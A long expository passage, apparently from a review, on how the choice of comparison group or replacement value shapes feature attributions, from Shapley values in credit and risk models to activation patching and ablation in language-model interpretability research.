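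Similarity is harder to measure when there are more features. Euclidean distance includes every feature, even irrelevant ones, and depends on the units in which each is measured. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested how well attributions predicted the model's output for nearby altered inputs, and found that a small bandwidth helped most in the datasets with the fewest features. They explain this by the difficulty of measuring distance in many dimensions.

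One way to check stability is to average the ordinary SHAP values of similar people and see whether the result resembles the person's own. For a 42-year-old in the Adult Income data, age had a positive attribution and education a negative one. Both signs reversed in the average over similar people, so that person should not rely much on either attribution.

### What attributions say about small changes

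Similar references also seem well suited to the common question of what would happen if a feature changed slightly. Attributions can mislead badly on this question. *Evaluating the methodological suitability of partial dependence plots and Shapley additive explanations* (2026) examines a model of complications after joint replacement, whose average predicted risk rises steadily from age 50 to 85. Yet the attribution for age was −0.064 for a 78-year-old patient and +0.031 for a 66-year-old, presumably because the patients' other features interact with age. It would be a mistake to read the negative attribution as a sign that age protects the older patient.

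Bilodeau and colleagues prove how far this problem can go. Their user wants to know which of two things a model does when one feature moves by at most $\delta$ from its current value, for example whether the prediction rises or falls. The user sees only the attributions. Let sensitivity and specificity be the chances of recognising each behaviour, in each case for the model that is hardest to judge. The theorem states that

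$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than tossing a coin.

The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The attributions satisfy efficiency, and for a model that adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal filling-in meet both conditions.
- Some reference values of the feature lie more than $\delta$ away from the explained case. One training example is enough.
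- The possible models are flexible enough to behave in any given way near the case and to follow straight lines elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can.

Two models that score applicants by income show the idea of the proof:

| Income | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Model B's score | 11 | 10 | 9 | 12 |

An applicant with an income of 4 scores 10 under both model A and model B. Someone with an income of 8 scores 12 under both, so comparing the applicant with that person gives income an attribution of 10 − 12 = −2 in each model. But a small rise in income helps the applicant under model A and hurts under model B. Changing a model's score at 8 could produce any other attribution without changing the scores near 4. With many references, changing the model far from the case can likewise shift the group's average score to produce a chosen attribution.

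This is a worst-case result, and real lenders' models may not be this bad. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image collections. They changed a feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions showed if the change had an effect, or in which direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and the narrow version of LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

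The theorem still applies to a nearby reference unless every reference value lies within $\delta$. Ghalebikesabi's smooth weights don't meet this condition, because distant cases keep a little weight. A bend in the model far away can still change the attribution, although it has to be much steeper to have the same effect. A strict cut-off meets the condition, but it doesn't guarantee a useful answer. If the references have incomes of 3 and 5, their average score is 10 under both models. Income then gets an attribution of zero in both, so an applicant in the middle of the neighbourhood learns nothing about the direction of income's effect.

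A single reference with an income of 5 separates the models, since income gets −1 under A and +1 under B. This works because income is the only feature used by the models on which the two people differ. With more differences, interactions between features can make the result unclear again. Comparing two people who differ in one feature amounts to running the model with that feature changed, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend for such questions. They prove that enough runs will give the right answer, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. In their example, checking whether a model responds to ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect a real effect more than 90% of the time.

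## Can a person's own goals select the comparison group?

Two refused applicants with identical applications can want different things from an explanation. One hopes to reapply next year, while the other suspects discrimination and may hire a lawyer. Choosing references only by outcome or by similarity gives both of them the same explanation. Watson's method, rational Shapley values, formalizes his pragmatism about explanation by also taking account of what each person wants and believes.

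### Relevant references

Watson calls the part of the data that suits a person's question the relevant subspace. Defining it means choosing a contrast outcome, the features to hold fixed, and a distribution for the rest. The contrast outcome is the result that the person wants to compare with their own, such as acceptance. Holding a feature fixed limits the group to cases whose value is the same as the person's, or close to it. The remaining features follow a marginal, conditional or interventional distribution. In simplified notation, a reference $r$ for the explained case $x$ comes from

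$$D\big(r \mid f(r) \in \mathcal{Y}^*,\; r_W = x_W\big),$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*$ contains the contrast outcomes and $W$ the fixed features.

For the lender's refused applicant, the contrast outcome is a score of at least 16, and more than one reference group meets the definition. If nothing is held fixed, all four accepted applicants qualify as references, and income is the main reason for the low score. Only one of them qualifies if income is held fixed, and the whole shortfall then comes from time in the job.

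### The reward

To choose between such groups, Watson borrows from decision theory. An explanation changes what a person believes, and the new beliefs may change what the person does. Let $h$ stand for the hypotheses the person is considering, $a$ for the actions open to them, and $u(a, h)$ for the utility of an action if a hypothesis is true. The reward of a group $G$, whose attributions are $\phi_G$, is the expected utility of the best action after seeing them:

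$$R(G) = \max_a \sum_h p(h \mid \phi_G)\,u(a, h).$$

Suppose a defendant receives a high risk score and suspects that the scoring tool is racially biased. Challenging the score is worth 10 to the defendant if the tool is biased and −5 if it is fair. Accepting it is worth 0. The defendant initially puts the chance of bias at 30%. A challenge then has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so accepting is better.

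Now an explanation gives race a large attribution. The defendant thinks this happens with 80% of biased tools and 20% of fair ones, so by Bayes' rule the chance of bias rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. A challenge is then worth about 4.5, which is the reward for the comparison group that produced the explanation. A comparison group that gave race a small attribution would lower the chance of bias to about 10%, so the defendant would accept the score and the reward would be 0.

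The rationality axiom requires the group with the highest reward. In outline, the algorithm searches for it in a loop:

1. Take the model, the explained case, and the person's beliefs, possible actions and utilities.
2. Choose a contrast outcome, the features to hold fixed and a distribution for the rest.
3. Collect the references that meet these conditions. If there are none, relax the conditions.
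4. Compute Shapley values against these references.
5. Update the person's beliefs and work out the reward. Revise the conditions and repeat for as long as the reward improves.

### Does the theorem single out one group?

Watson's Theorem 3.1 states that rational Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy both the four Shapley axioms and the rationality axiom. If true, this would solve the problem the original uniqueness result left open, because the axioms would determine the value function as well as how to divide it among the features.

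Once the group is fixed, the four older axioms determine the attributions as usual. The proof for the new axiom relies on the claim that a group with a lower reward must violate the definition of a relevant subspace. But the definition involves only the contrast outcome, the fixed features and the distribution, not the reward. In the lender's example, an applicant who can easily wait a year but can't earn more might get a higher reward from the group that matches on income, yet the four accepted applicants would still satisfy every condition in the definition.

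Adding "has the highest reward" to the definition would repair the proof, but the theorem would then be true by definition. The definition would also need a rule for ties, which are common. In the defendant's case, a challenge is worthwhile only if the chance of bias exceeds one third. Every comparison group that leaves the chance below one third has a reward of 0, though the attributions may differ widely.

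An ideally rational person can face a tie among all comparison groups. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation cannot improve the expected performance of an ideal agent who already has the features and the prediction, because the explanation is computed from these two things and adds no information. Suppose an ideal doctor has a patient's full record and a model's prediction, and knows how both relate to the disease. Every comparison group would leave this doctor's expected utility unchanged, so the axiom could not choose between them.

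Explanations can still help real doctors, who miss some of the information in a record, and the defendant, who is asking about an unfamiliar model. But calculating the reward then requires knowing how an imperfect reasoner will respond to a chart of attributions, which is much harder to work out than a list of utilities.

### A defendant who suspects bias

In his audit of a model trained to imitate COMPAS, Watson compared 264 defendants rated high-risk with 356 lower-risk defendants of similar age who had a prior offence. This comparison suits a defendant who suspects racial bias. Age and criminal record are obvious alternative reasons for a high score, and roughly matching the groups on both leaves these factors less to explain. Race then stands out more, so the defendant considers bias more probable and expects a greater reward from challenging the score.

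A higher reward doesn't make the explanation more accurate. Attributions against all defendants would be just as accurate, but they would answer a different question. The matched group gives better evidence about bias because it removes rival explanations, and that would be true even if the result had shown no sign of bias. The reward formula leaves out this advantage. If race's attribution had been small, the reward would have been 0, even though the defendant would have learned that a challenge was probably hopeless.

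One remedy is to judge a group before seeing its result. With the invented figures above, the defendant has a 38% chance of seeing a large attribution, worth 4.5, and a 62% chance of seeing a small one, worth 0, so the comparison has an expected value of about 1.7. Statisticians call this the value of information. Choosing by this value favours groups that help distinguish biased tools from fair ones, whereas rewarding groups after the result is known favours those that happen to make bias look likely.

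Other decision-based accounts use the real situation to score an explanation. Guo and colleagues define its behavioural value as the difference it makes to the average utility of people's actual decisions. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* also counts what the listener gains in the actual situation, compared with acting on prior beliefs. If the tool is fair and an explanation leads the defendant to challenge the tool, the explanation scores −5 by that measure, although its reward from the defendant's point of view was 4.5. Neither score can be calculated when the explanation is given, because nobody yet knows whether the tool is fair. Researchers can estimate an average over many past cases, but only those in which the truth eventually came out.

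### The charge of confirmation bias

If people can choose their own comparison group, they may choose the one that confirms what they already think. Watson gives three replies to this objection. If someone sets so many requirements that no case in the data meets them all, they will get no explanation. If only a few cases meet them, the attributions will be unstable, which should warn the user not to rely on them. And because the method requires users to state their choices, anyone else can inspect and dispute them.

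The replies about empty and small groups rule out only extreme demands. The COMPAS comparison used 356 references, which is not especially small. An analyst who can apply or leave out each of ten conditions has 1,024 possible groups to choose from, and in a large dataset many of them will have hundreds of members. A stable answer can still come from a biased choice, since a large group chosen for the answer it produces will produce that answer reliably.

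Disclosure is the best of the three replies, but it has to include the groups that the analyst tried and rejected. Suppose the defendant's lawyer tries ten groups and reports only the most damning. If the results were independent, a fair tool would give race a large attribution at least once in 89% of such searches, since $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$. A damning result should then raise the chance of bias only from 30% to 32%, and a challenge would still lose on average. A defendant who hears about only that one group will put the chance at 63% and go ahead with the challenge. Real groups overlap, so their results are not independent and the effect would be weaker. Still, the algorithm itself searches in this way, because it keeps revising the group as long as the reward goes up.

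Watson could correctly reply that a rational person would know about the search and discount its result. But the size of the discount depends on how many groups the algorithm tried and how similar they were, and an ordinary defendant can't work it out. It is simpler to fix the group before computing any attributions, just as researchers register a trial's plan in advance.

### Two patients with the same data

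The diabetes experiment concerns two patients, Bert and Ernie, who have identical data but different diets. The model makes the same prediction for both. In Watson's results, body mass index ranks above blood pressure for Bert, with an attribution of 94.9. The order is reversed for Ernie, with an attribution of 66.9 for blood pressure.

This can look like a mistake, since the model can't tell the two men apart. But people can be at lower risk in different ways. Suppose a linear model adds 5 points of risk for each unit of body mass index and 1 point for each unit of blood pressure, and both patients have values of 32 and 140:

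| Lower-risk reference (body mass index, blood pressure) | Body mass index | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| (24, 130) | +40 | +10 |
| (30, 110) | +10 | +30 |

A patient who could realistically lose a lot of weight may learn more from the slimmer comparison group, and one who can't may learn more from the other group. Both explanations are correct, and each concerns a change the patient receiving it might make.

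However, Watson doesn't state which groups produced Bert's and Ernie's figures, so readers can't check whether the men's diets determined the choice of groups or were added afterwards as an illustration. The example also shows that an attribution can hide the preference behind it. A reader who sees only that blood pressure matters more for Ernie may think his body works differently from Bert's, when the difference comes from the people chosen for comparison.

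Preferences can instead affect the choice of advice directly. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and Teso, 2022) describes a program that estimates how difficult different actions are for a particular user by asking the user to choose among several options. It then searches for an easy series of actions that would reverse the decision. In tests on real-world datasets, it found good plans after a handful of rounds of questions. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) also estimates these difficulties before recommending changes, and its recommendations account for the remaining uncertainty in the estimates.

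Few people could write down their utilities, which is a practical problem for rational Shapley values. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of eliciting these utilities in a mock loan application. A guided program proposed one plan at a time, and users rated the plan from "terrible" to "great" and each change in it from very difficult to very easy. The other program showed several plans and let users adjust any feature.

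The ratings of the two programs did not differ significantly. Some users enjoyed the freedom of the second, but one complained that "it took too much time and confused me". The study had only twelve participants, all playing fictional applicants, so it can't show whether either program identifies what real applicants want. One of the correlations it reports is 2.6, which is impossible.

### Ruth's age

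In the German credit experiment, Ruth scores 0.73 and needs 0.74 for a loan. The average score is 0.70, so an explanation that compares her with all applicants explains why she scored 0.03 above average, when she wants to know why she was refused. Choosing acceptance as the contrast outcome makes the total negative, as it should be for a refusal. This is the clearest success among Watson's examples, though it uses only the outcome Ruth wanted, not her beliefs or utilities. Merrick and Taly's question about the B+ student would lead to the same kind of comparison group.

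Ruth's largest attribution is −0.168, for age, which she can't change. Its size is nearly 17 times the 0.01 by which she missed the threshold, so the explanation covers much more than her shortfall. Either the references score far above the threshold, or her other features offset much of the effect of age. If Ruth wants advice, the method can hold age fixed, so that it compares her only with accepted applicants of her age and gives age an attribution of zero. But if she wants to know whether the lender treats people of her age unfairly, holding age fixed would hide the effect she is looking for.

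Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, found that standard explanations on the German data usually give unhelpful reasons. For each refused applicant, they listed the four features with the highest SHAP scores, then checked whether changing any one of them would lead to acceptance. With a logistic regression, none of the four worked for any applicant, although about 74% of those refused could have been accepted after changing a single feature. With a collection of decision trees, none of the four worked for 99% of the refused applicants, although about 68% could have been accepted after a single change.

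Leaving out unchangeable features such as age helped somewhat, but about two-thirds of the lists still contained no feature that would work alone. These tests used standard SHAP. References chosen for Ruth's goals might do better, but Watson reports no comparable test.

Cheon and colleagues propose scoring features by how often changing them works. In one example, the model rejects a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. Having two loans or none would lead to acceptance, but having one would not, so the number of loans scores ⅔. Adding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1. Age can't change, so it scores 0. The method needs no comparison group, but someone still has to specify which changes are possible, and a version of the score can also account for how difficult they are. A person's circumstances enter the score through these specifications, where they can be checked. The method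 would suit Ruth if she wants the loan, but not if she wants to know how the lender treated other people.

### Finding the contrast a person has in mind

In Ruth's case, the contrast outcome was the most useful information for choosing the comparison group, and it is usually easier to find out than a set of utilities. But people often leave it unstated. When someone asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly said it was because that's where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

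*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses this story to introduce experiments on how listeners infer the foil. About 200 people read 15 short stories, such as one in which Sally opens a window. One group chose what a person asking "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind. The other groups judged which event could happen next, which was closest to what happened, or which could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead correlated best with the chosen foils, at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. Listeners apparently work out what the questioner finds surprising once the outcome is known.

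Language models were less reliable at this. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded, matched people's most common choice in 10 of the 15 stories, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 12. Two smaller models matched it in 6 and 5, and picking at random from the three options would give 5 on average. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state their foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question. Newer models may well do better, but the advice is easy to follow.

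Choosing a comparison group that fits the question can change whether an explanation shows discrimination. In invented data from Pliatsika, a survival show answers 28,000 candidates with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Men with moderate muscle mass get a "maybe", but women with the same muscle mass also need a height above 50. A woman with moderate muscle mass and a height of 47 gets a "no", and her agent asks why it wasn't a "maybe". When she is compared with all candidates, muscle mass is the main reason. When she is compared with the candidates who got a "maybe", and the explanation covers only whether the answer is "maybe", muscle mass contributes nothing and sex becomes the main reason.

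The rules are known here, so there is a right answer to check against. The contestant already has enough muscle for a "maybe", and only a different sex or a greater height would have earned her one. Applying the rules directly gives sex an attribution of about −0.57 and height −0.43. The example changes both the comparison group and the output being explained, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the group alone. But both changes follow from the agent's question and don't require knowing what the agent would gain from the answer.

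If the foil remains unclear, a program can cover every possible foil. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) takes this approach for software that acts on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It includes every factor that helps explain the action against any valid alternative. The same rule would work poorly for the lender's refused applicant. The main reason for the refusal changes with each comparison group, so the combined answer would list every feature in the model.

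*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* deals with unknown goals differently, using a game in which the listener faces various situations that might have arisen and must choose something to change to alter the outcome. A good explanation helps the listener win. This is a sensible default for an applicant who wants the loan, but it favours causes that people could use to control the outcome, so it is less suited to a defendant who wants to know whether race affected the prediction.

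### Whose utilities count?

Watson's formula takes the utilities of one person, while most disputed decisions involve at least two. Suppose the county that uses the risk tool must decide whether to keep it. Keeping it is worth 10 to the county if the tool is fair and −10 if it is biased, and withdrawing it is worth 0. If the county has the same beliefs as the defendant, the same explanations have these rewards:

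| Explanation | Chance of bias | Defendant's reward | County's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0 | 4 |
| Race gets a small attribution | 10% | 0 | 8.1 |
| Race gets a large attribution | 63% | 4.5 | 0 |

The defendant's reward is highest for a group that makes bias look likely, while the county's is highest for one that makes it look unlikely. Comparing defendants only with others of the same race would be ideal for the county, since race would then get an attribution of zero. An explanation based on the county's utilities satisfies the rationality axiom as well as one based on the defendant's. The axiom can't settle a disagreement between them, because under it each side should prefer its own group.

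In practice, the organisation with the model usually runs the software. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* assumes for simplicity that the explainer knows the true situation and wants only to help the listener, and suggests that later work could drop both assumptions. A lender that fears a lawsuit or has something to sell doesn't fit the second assumption. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* proposes a platform that would pay for explanations by combining them with automated advertising. If the advertisers included debt-consolidation firms, the platform would earn more from explanations that stress debts. It wouldn't have to falsify anything for the lender's refused applicant, because comparing the applicant with all eight past applicants already makes debts the only reason.

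*Explanation Hacking* (2024) argues that explanations designed to be actionable invite manipulation, and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. This change would remove one motive for choosing a convenient group, but people who want to understand a decision still need a comparison.

Selecting the comparison group without using utilities would remove more of the conflict. The person affected could choose the contrast outcome and the features to hold fixed, since these define the question. The organisation could then apply those choices without learning what anyone stood to gain from the result. In the earlier example, the defendant and the county would agree on the 356 references before either side saw how much weight race gets.

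## What replaces a word or an internal component in a language model?

A lender's model has a fixed list of features, but a language model takes text of any length. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To find out how much an earlier word contributed to the output, researchers often remove the word and measure the change. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes this approach as common but computationally intensive. Researchers also have to choose what to put in the word's place, as they do when they remove a loan applicant's debts from the input to a lender's model.

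### Removing a word

Deleting a word shifts every later word and may leave a sentence that nobody would write, so researchers usually replace the word in place. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and one option is to set all of these numbers to zero. Another is to substitute a token with no ordinary meaning, such as the padding that fills unused space or the end-of-text marker, which *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses.

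None of these necessarily means "no information" to the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token as the baseline for a model that saw mask tokens constantly in training. It points out that ordinary left-to-right models have no equivalent, because they never learned to treat a zero embedding or padding as a missing word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token and assumes this removes the word's meaning without side effects. This assumption is safe only for models that learned to treat a mask token as a missing word.

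*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) checked whether the choice of replacement affects comparisons between attribution methods. The main test replaced important words with zeros, and a second test used padding tokens. With padding, the paper's own method came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and its ranking against the other methods stayed the same for two of the three model families. The paper avoids end-of-text markers because models may attend to them regardless of the text's content, although in one family the padding token is also the end-of-text marker.

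A substitute word keeps the sentence natural. For example, replacing "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum" in "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the likely completion from Paris to Rome. This makes the comparison explicit, but, as with any single reference, the explanation gives no credit to the words the two sentences share.

### Why this word and not another

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied the idea of fact and foil to language models. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Standard attributions often attribute this prediction mostly to the last word, "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". This requirement rules out most of the vocabulary but doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying".

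Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the model's output for word $y$ after text $x$, and let $x_{\neg i}$ be the same text with zeros in place of token $i$. For the predicted word $t$ and a foil $f$, the contrastive attribution is

$$S_i = \big[q(t \mid x) - q(t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(f \mid x) - q(f \mid x_{\neg i})\big].$$

The word "from" contributes about equally to "barking" and "crying", so its contributions roughly cancel, while "dog" contributes more to "barking". If the foil is "walking" instead of "crying", "stop" becomes important. Choosing a foil does not determine what replaces the input word. Here, the replacement is a row of zeros.

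Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and collected 4,000 answers. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% with ordinary attributions based on removing words, and 64.6% with the contrastive version. They called the contrastive explanations useful 65% of the time, compared with 47% for the ordinary ones. The gain in accuracy came entirely from cases where GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, but the students were right in only 52% of those cases, when guessing at random would give 50%.

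When a language model makes a real mistake, no foil (the alternative token to compare with its output) is given in advance. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) first searches the model's ten most likely tokens for one that would lead to a more correct answer. If there is none, it searches the ten most likely tokens of a stronger related model, and if that also fails, a person chooses. This is sensible for debugging, but it makes the explanation depend on the analyst's idea of the right answer.

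In a long answer, the model's earlier words become inputs to its later ones, so an explanation must also choose whether to give those words credit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that they deserve credit when the question is why the next token appeared. When the question is which part of the prompt led to the whole answer, the same method gives a different attribution map. *DeltaTrace* addresses this second kind of question by holding the answer fixed and measuring how its probability changes without parts of the prompt.

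### Components inside the model

An explanation can also attribute an output to parts of the model. Most language models are transformers, which consist of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which processes the information at each position. A component's activation is the list of numbers it outputs for a particular text.

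Ablation disables a component by overwriting its activation. Activation patching overwrites the activation with the one the component produces when the model processes another text. Researchers use both to find circuits, small sets of components responsible for some behaviour.

Let $A(x)$ be a component's activation on text $x$, and let $M(x; a)$ be the model's output on $x$ when $a$ replaces that activation. The component's effect is then

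$$M(x; A(x)) - M(x; a).$$

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, stress that an effect measured by patching depends on the text that supplies $a$ as well as on $x$, so it is not a fixed property of the component. The four usual replacements make different comparisons:

1. Zero ablation sets $a = 0$ and compares the component with one that outputs nothing. The component may never produce such an activation on any real text.
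2. Mean ablation uses the average activation over a dataset, $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$. It removes what varies from text to text and keeps what stays the same.
3. Resample ablation uses $A(X')$ for a random other text. Averaged over many texts, this is the counterpart of marginal filling-in.
4. Counterfactual ablation uses the activation from a contrast prompt, which differs from $x$ in one chosen respect.

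The standard test case is a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a 2019 model, completes with "Mary". Suppose one component adds 6 points to the score for "Mary" and 4 to the score for "John". On prompts where John is the right answer, it adds 4 and 6. Mary and John are the only names in the dataset, and each is the right answer half the time. If the rest of the model just adds up points, the effects are:

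| Replacement | Points for Mary, John | Fall in Mary's score | Fall in Mary's lead over John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Mean | 5, 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Random other prompt | 6, 4 or 4, 6 | 0 or 2 (average 1) | 0 or 4 (average 2) |
| Contrast prompt with John as the answer | 4, 6 | 2 | 4 |

Zero ablation makes the component look six times as important as mean ablation does when only Mary's score is measured. Most of the component's output raises the scores of names in general, and only zero ablation removes that part. The two methods agree on the difference between Mary's and John's scores, because support for both names cancels. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends measuring this difference for that reason. Using the contrast prompt changes the difference twice as much as either ablation does, because it reverses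 the component's contribution instead of removing it.

### What the contrast prompt picks out

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of how the contrast defines the explanation. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds where the model stores the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where it handles the landmark. Both experiments explain the same output, "Rome", but they can identify different components.

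They list several contrasts for the sentence about John and Mary, including these:

| Names in order | What differs from the original | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | The right name and its position | Components that track either |
| Mary, John, Mary | The right name, but not its position | Components that track the name itself |
| John, Mary, Alice | No name occurs twice | Components that depend on the repetition |
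| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the names | Components for the whole task of choosing the name |

Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced GPT-2 small's circuit for this task mostly by hand. Some heads detect that John occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this to steer attention away from John, and name mover heads copy the remaining name into the prediction.

Zhang and Nanda tested how much of this circuit they could recover with different contrasts. For each of 500 prompts, they ran the model on the contrast prompt and restored one head's original activation at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the first two names to random ones, almost every variant of the method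 detected all three name movers. A researcher who tried only the first contrast would have missed most of the circuit's final step.

Multiple-choice questions have the same ambiguity. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses one contrast that changes the correct option's symbol and another that changes its content. Roughly, the symbol contrast is suited to finding how the model picks the letter to print, and the content contrast is suited to finding how it picks the answer.

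A contrast can also be too different or too similar. *CircuitSteer* (2026) looked for the components behind sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in a version of Google's Gemma. When the contrast was general text from Wikipedia or the web instead of matched multiple-choice prompts, the resulting circuit had no effect on the behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, warns against using a paraphrase as the contrast when searching for a circuit, because a prompt with the same answer leaves no difference to trace. Between these extremes, the choice may matter less. In protein models, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found that several contrasts led to the same core components, though some produced larger circuits than others.

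The contrast prompt also sets the scale for judging an explanation. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. The usual faithfulness score is the share of the gap between the model's outputs on the contrast prompt and the original that the circuit recovers. On one marketing question, the model's preference for the correct option was −0.04, falling to −0.16 on the contrast prompt, and the circuit alone gave 0.10. Because the gap was only 0.12, the circuit appeared to recover 215% of it. Wu and Barez's own measure penalises overshooting as well as falling short, and this circuit scored 0. By that measure, circuits with 1.3% of a model's connections recovered about 60% of its behaviour on average for single questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

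The direction of patching also matters. Suppose component C switches on only if components A and B are both on. Both are on for the original prompt and off for the contrast prompt. Restoring A alone in the contrast run has no effect on C, because B is still off, but removing A from the original run switches C off. Heimersheim and Nanda use this case to show that the two directions can give different results. The results swap if either A or B is enough to switch C on. A Shapley value would average the two directions and give A and B half the credit each in both cases.

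### How much the replacement changes the results

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the name circuit. In the original evaluation, with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the circuit recovered 87% of the right name's lead. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. Other choices, such as ablating connections instead of whole components, also changed the score, and some combinations put it above 100% or below 0%.

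Resampling and zero ablation can disagree about whether a component matters. This happens in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about each character's position. Positions are the same in every text, so resampling from another text leaves this information intact and the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes the information and makes the connection look essential. Researchers had used resampling to search for the circuit but scored the results against the correct circuit for zero ablation, so three search algorithms seemed to make mistakes. A later study found that all three were perfect when scored against the correct circuit for resampling.

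Newer tests suggest that the choice between zero and mean ablation often matters less. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits from five models on six tasks and found that the accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. Their main finding also held under both methods. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit did. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with zero ablation and 1.6 with mean ablation.

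*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests that zero and mean ablation give similar results when a model's average activations are close to zero. This was true of most of the models it tested, and the correlation between the two methods in those models was at least 0.988. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations often weren't close to zero. Much of the earlier work used GPT-2, so that work may exaggerate how much the two methods disagree in other models.

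The contrast prompt may still matter, because Li and Subramani used the same contrast prompts to find the circuits before removing them in two ways, so their test covers only the removal step. How researchers score components also matters a great deal. When two scoring methods were applied to the same task, only 23% of the components that either method selected were selected by both. When one of those methods was applied to two different tasks, 56% of the components it selected for either task were selected for both.

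Removing components one at a time causes errors that changing the replacement doesn't fix. Some attention heads are backups that take over when a main head fails, so removing them has little effect while the main head works. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find these backups in GPT-2 small using four different replacements. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ablating one head at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement. The paper's method, which takes other ablations into account, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four.

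### Is one replacement best?

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that one is. They distinguish two ways in which replacing an activation can harm the output. The model loses information that the component provided, which they call deletion. The replacement may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, an activation from a prompt about John can push the model towards "John". They want to measure deletion alone, so they choose the constant that does the least damage over a dataset $D$:

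$$a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[L\big(M(x; a), M(x)\big)\big],$$

where $L$ measures how far the output is from the model's normal output. No replacement chosen independently of the text can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average damage over a mixture can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

They compared the methods on the name task in GPT-2 small:

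| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation, as a share of this method's damage | Rank correlation with the contrast prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| Random other prompt | 18% | 0.83 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.91 |

The shares are for the median component. In theory, optimal ablation was certain to do the least damage, but the size of the gap suggests that most of what the older methods measured was spoofing. The hand-traced circuit provides better evidence, because nobody used optimal ablation to find it. The best circuit of the same size did only 29% less damage than the hand-traced one under optimal ablation, while even smaller circuits did about 85% less under the other methods. The 85% figure would mean that the careful manual tracing was badly wrong.

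Miller and colleagues take the opposite view, that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". In their view, a researcher should use zero ablation if the explanation is meant to include how the model decides to print a name, and mean ablation if it takes that decision for granted.

Optimal ablation still requires this choice, because the best constant depends on the dataset. If every prompt calls for a name, as in the example with 6 and 4 points, the best constant keeps the general support for names. If the dataset also includes prompts that call for verbs, no single constant can suit both kinds of prompt, and losing that support counts as damage. Li and Janson's answer is unique only after someone has chosen the dataset, much as the Shapley axioms' answer is unique only for a given value function.

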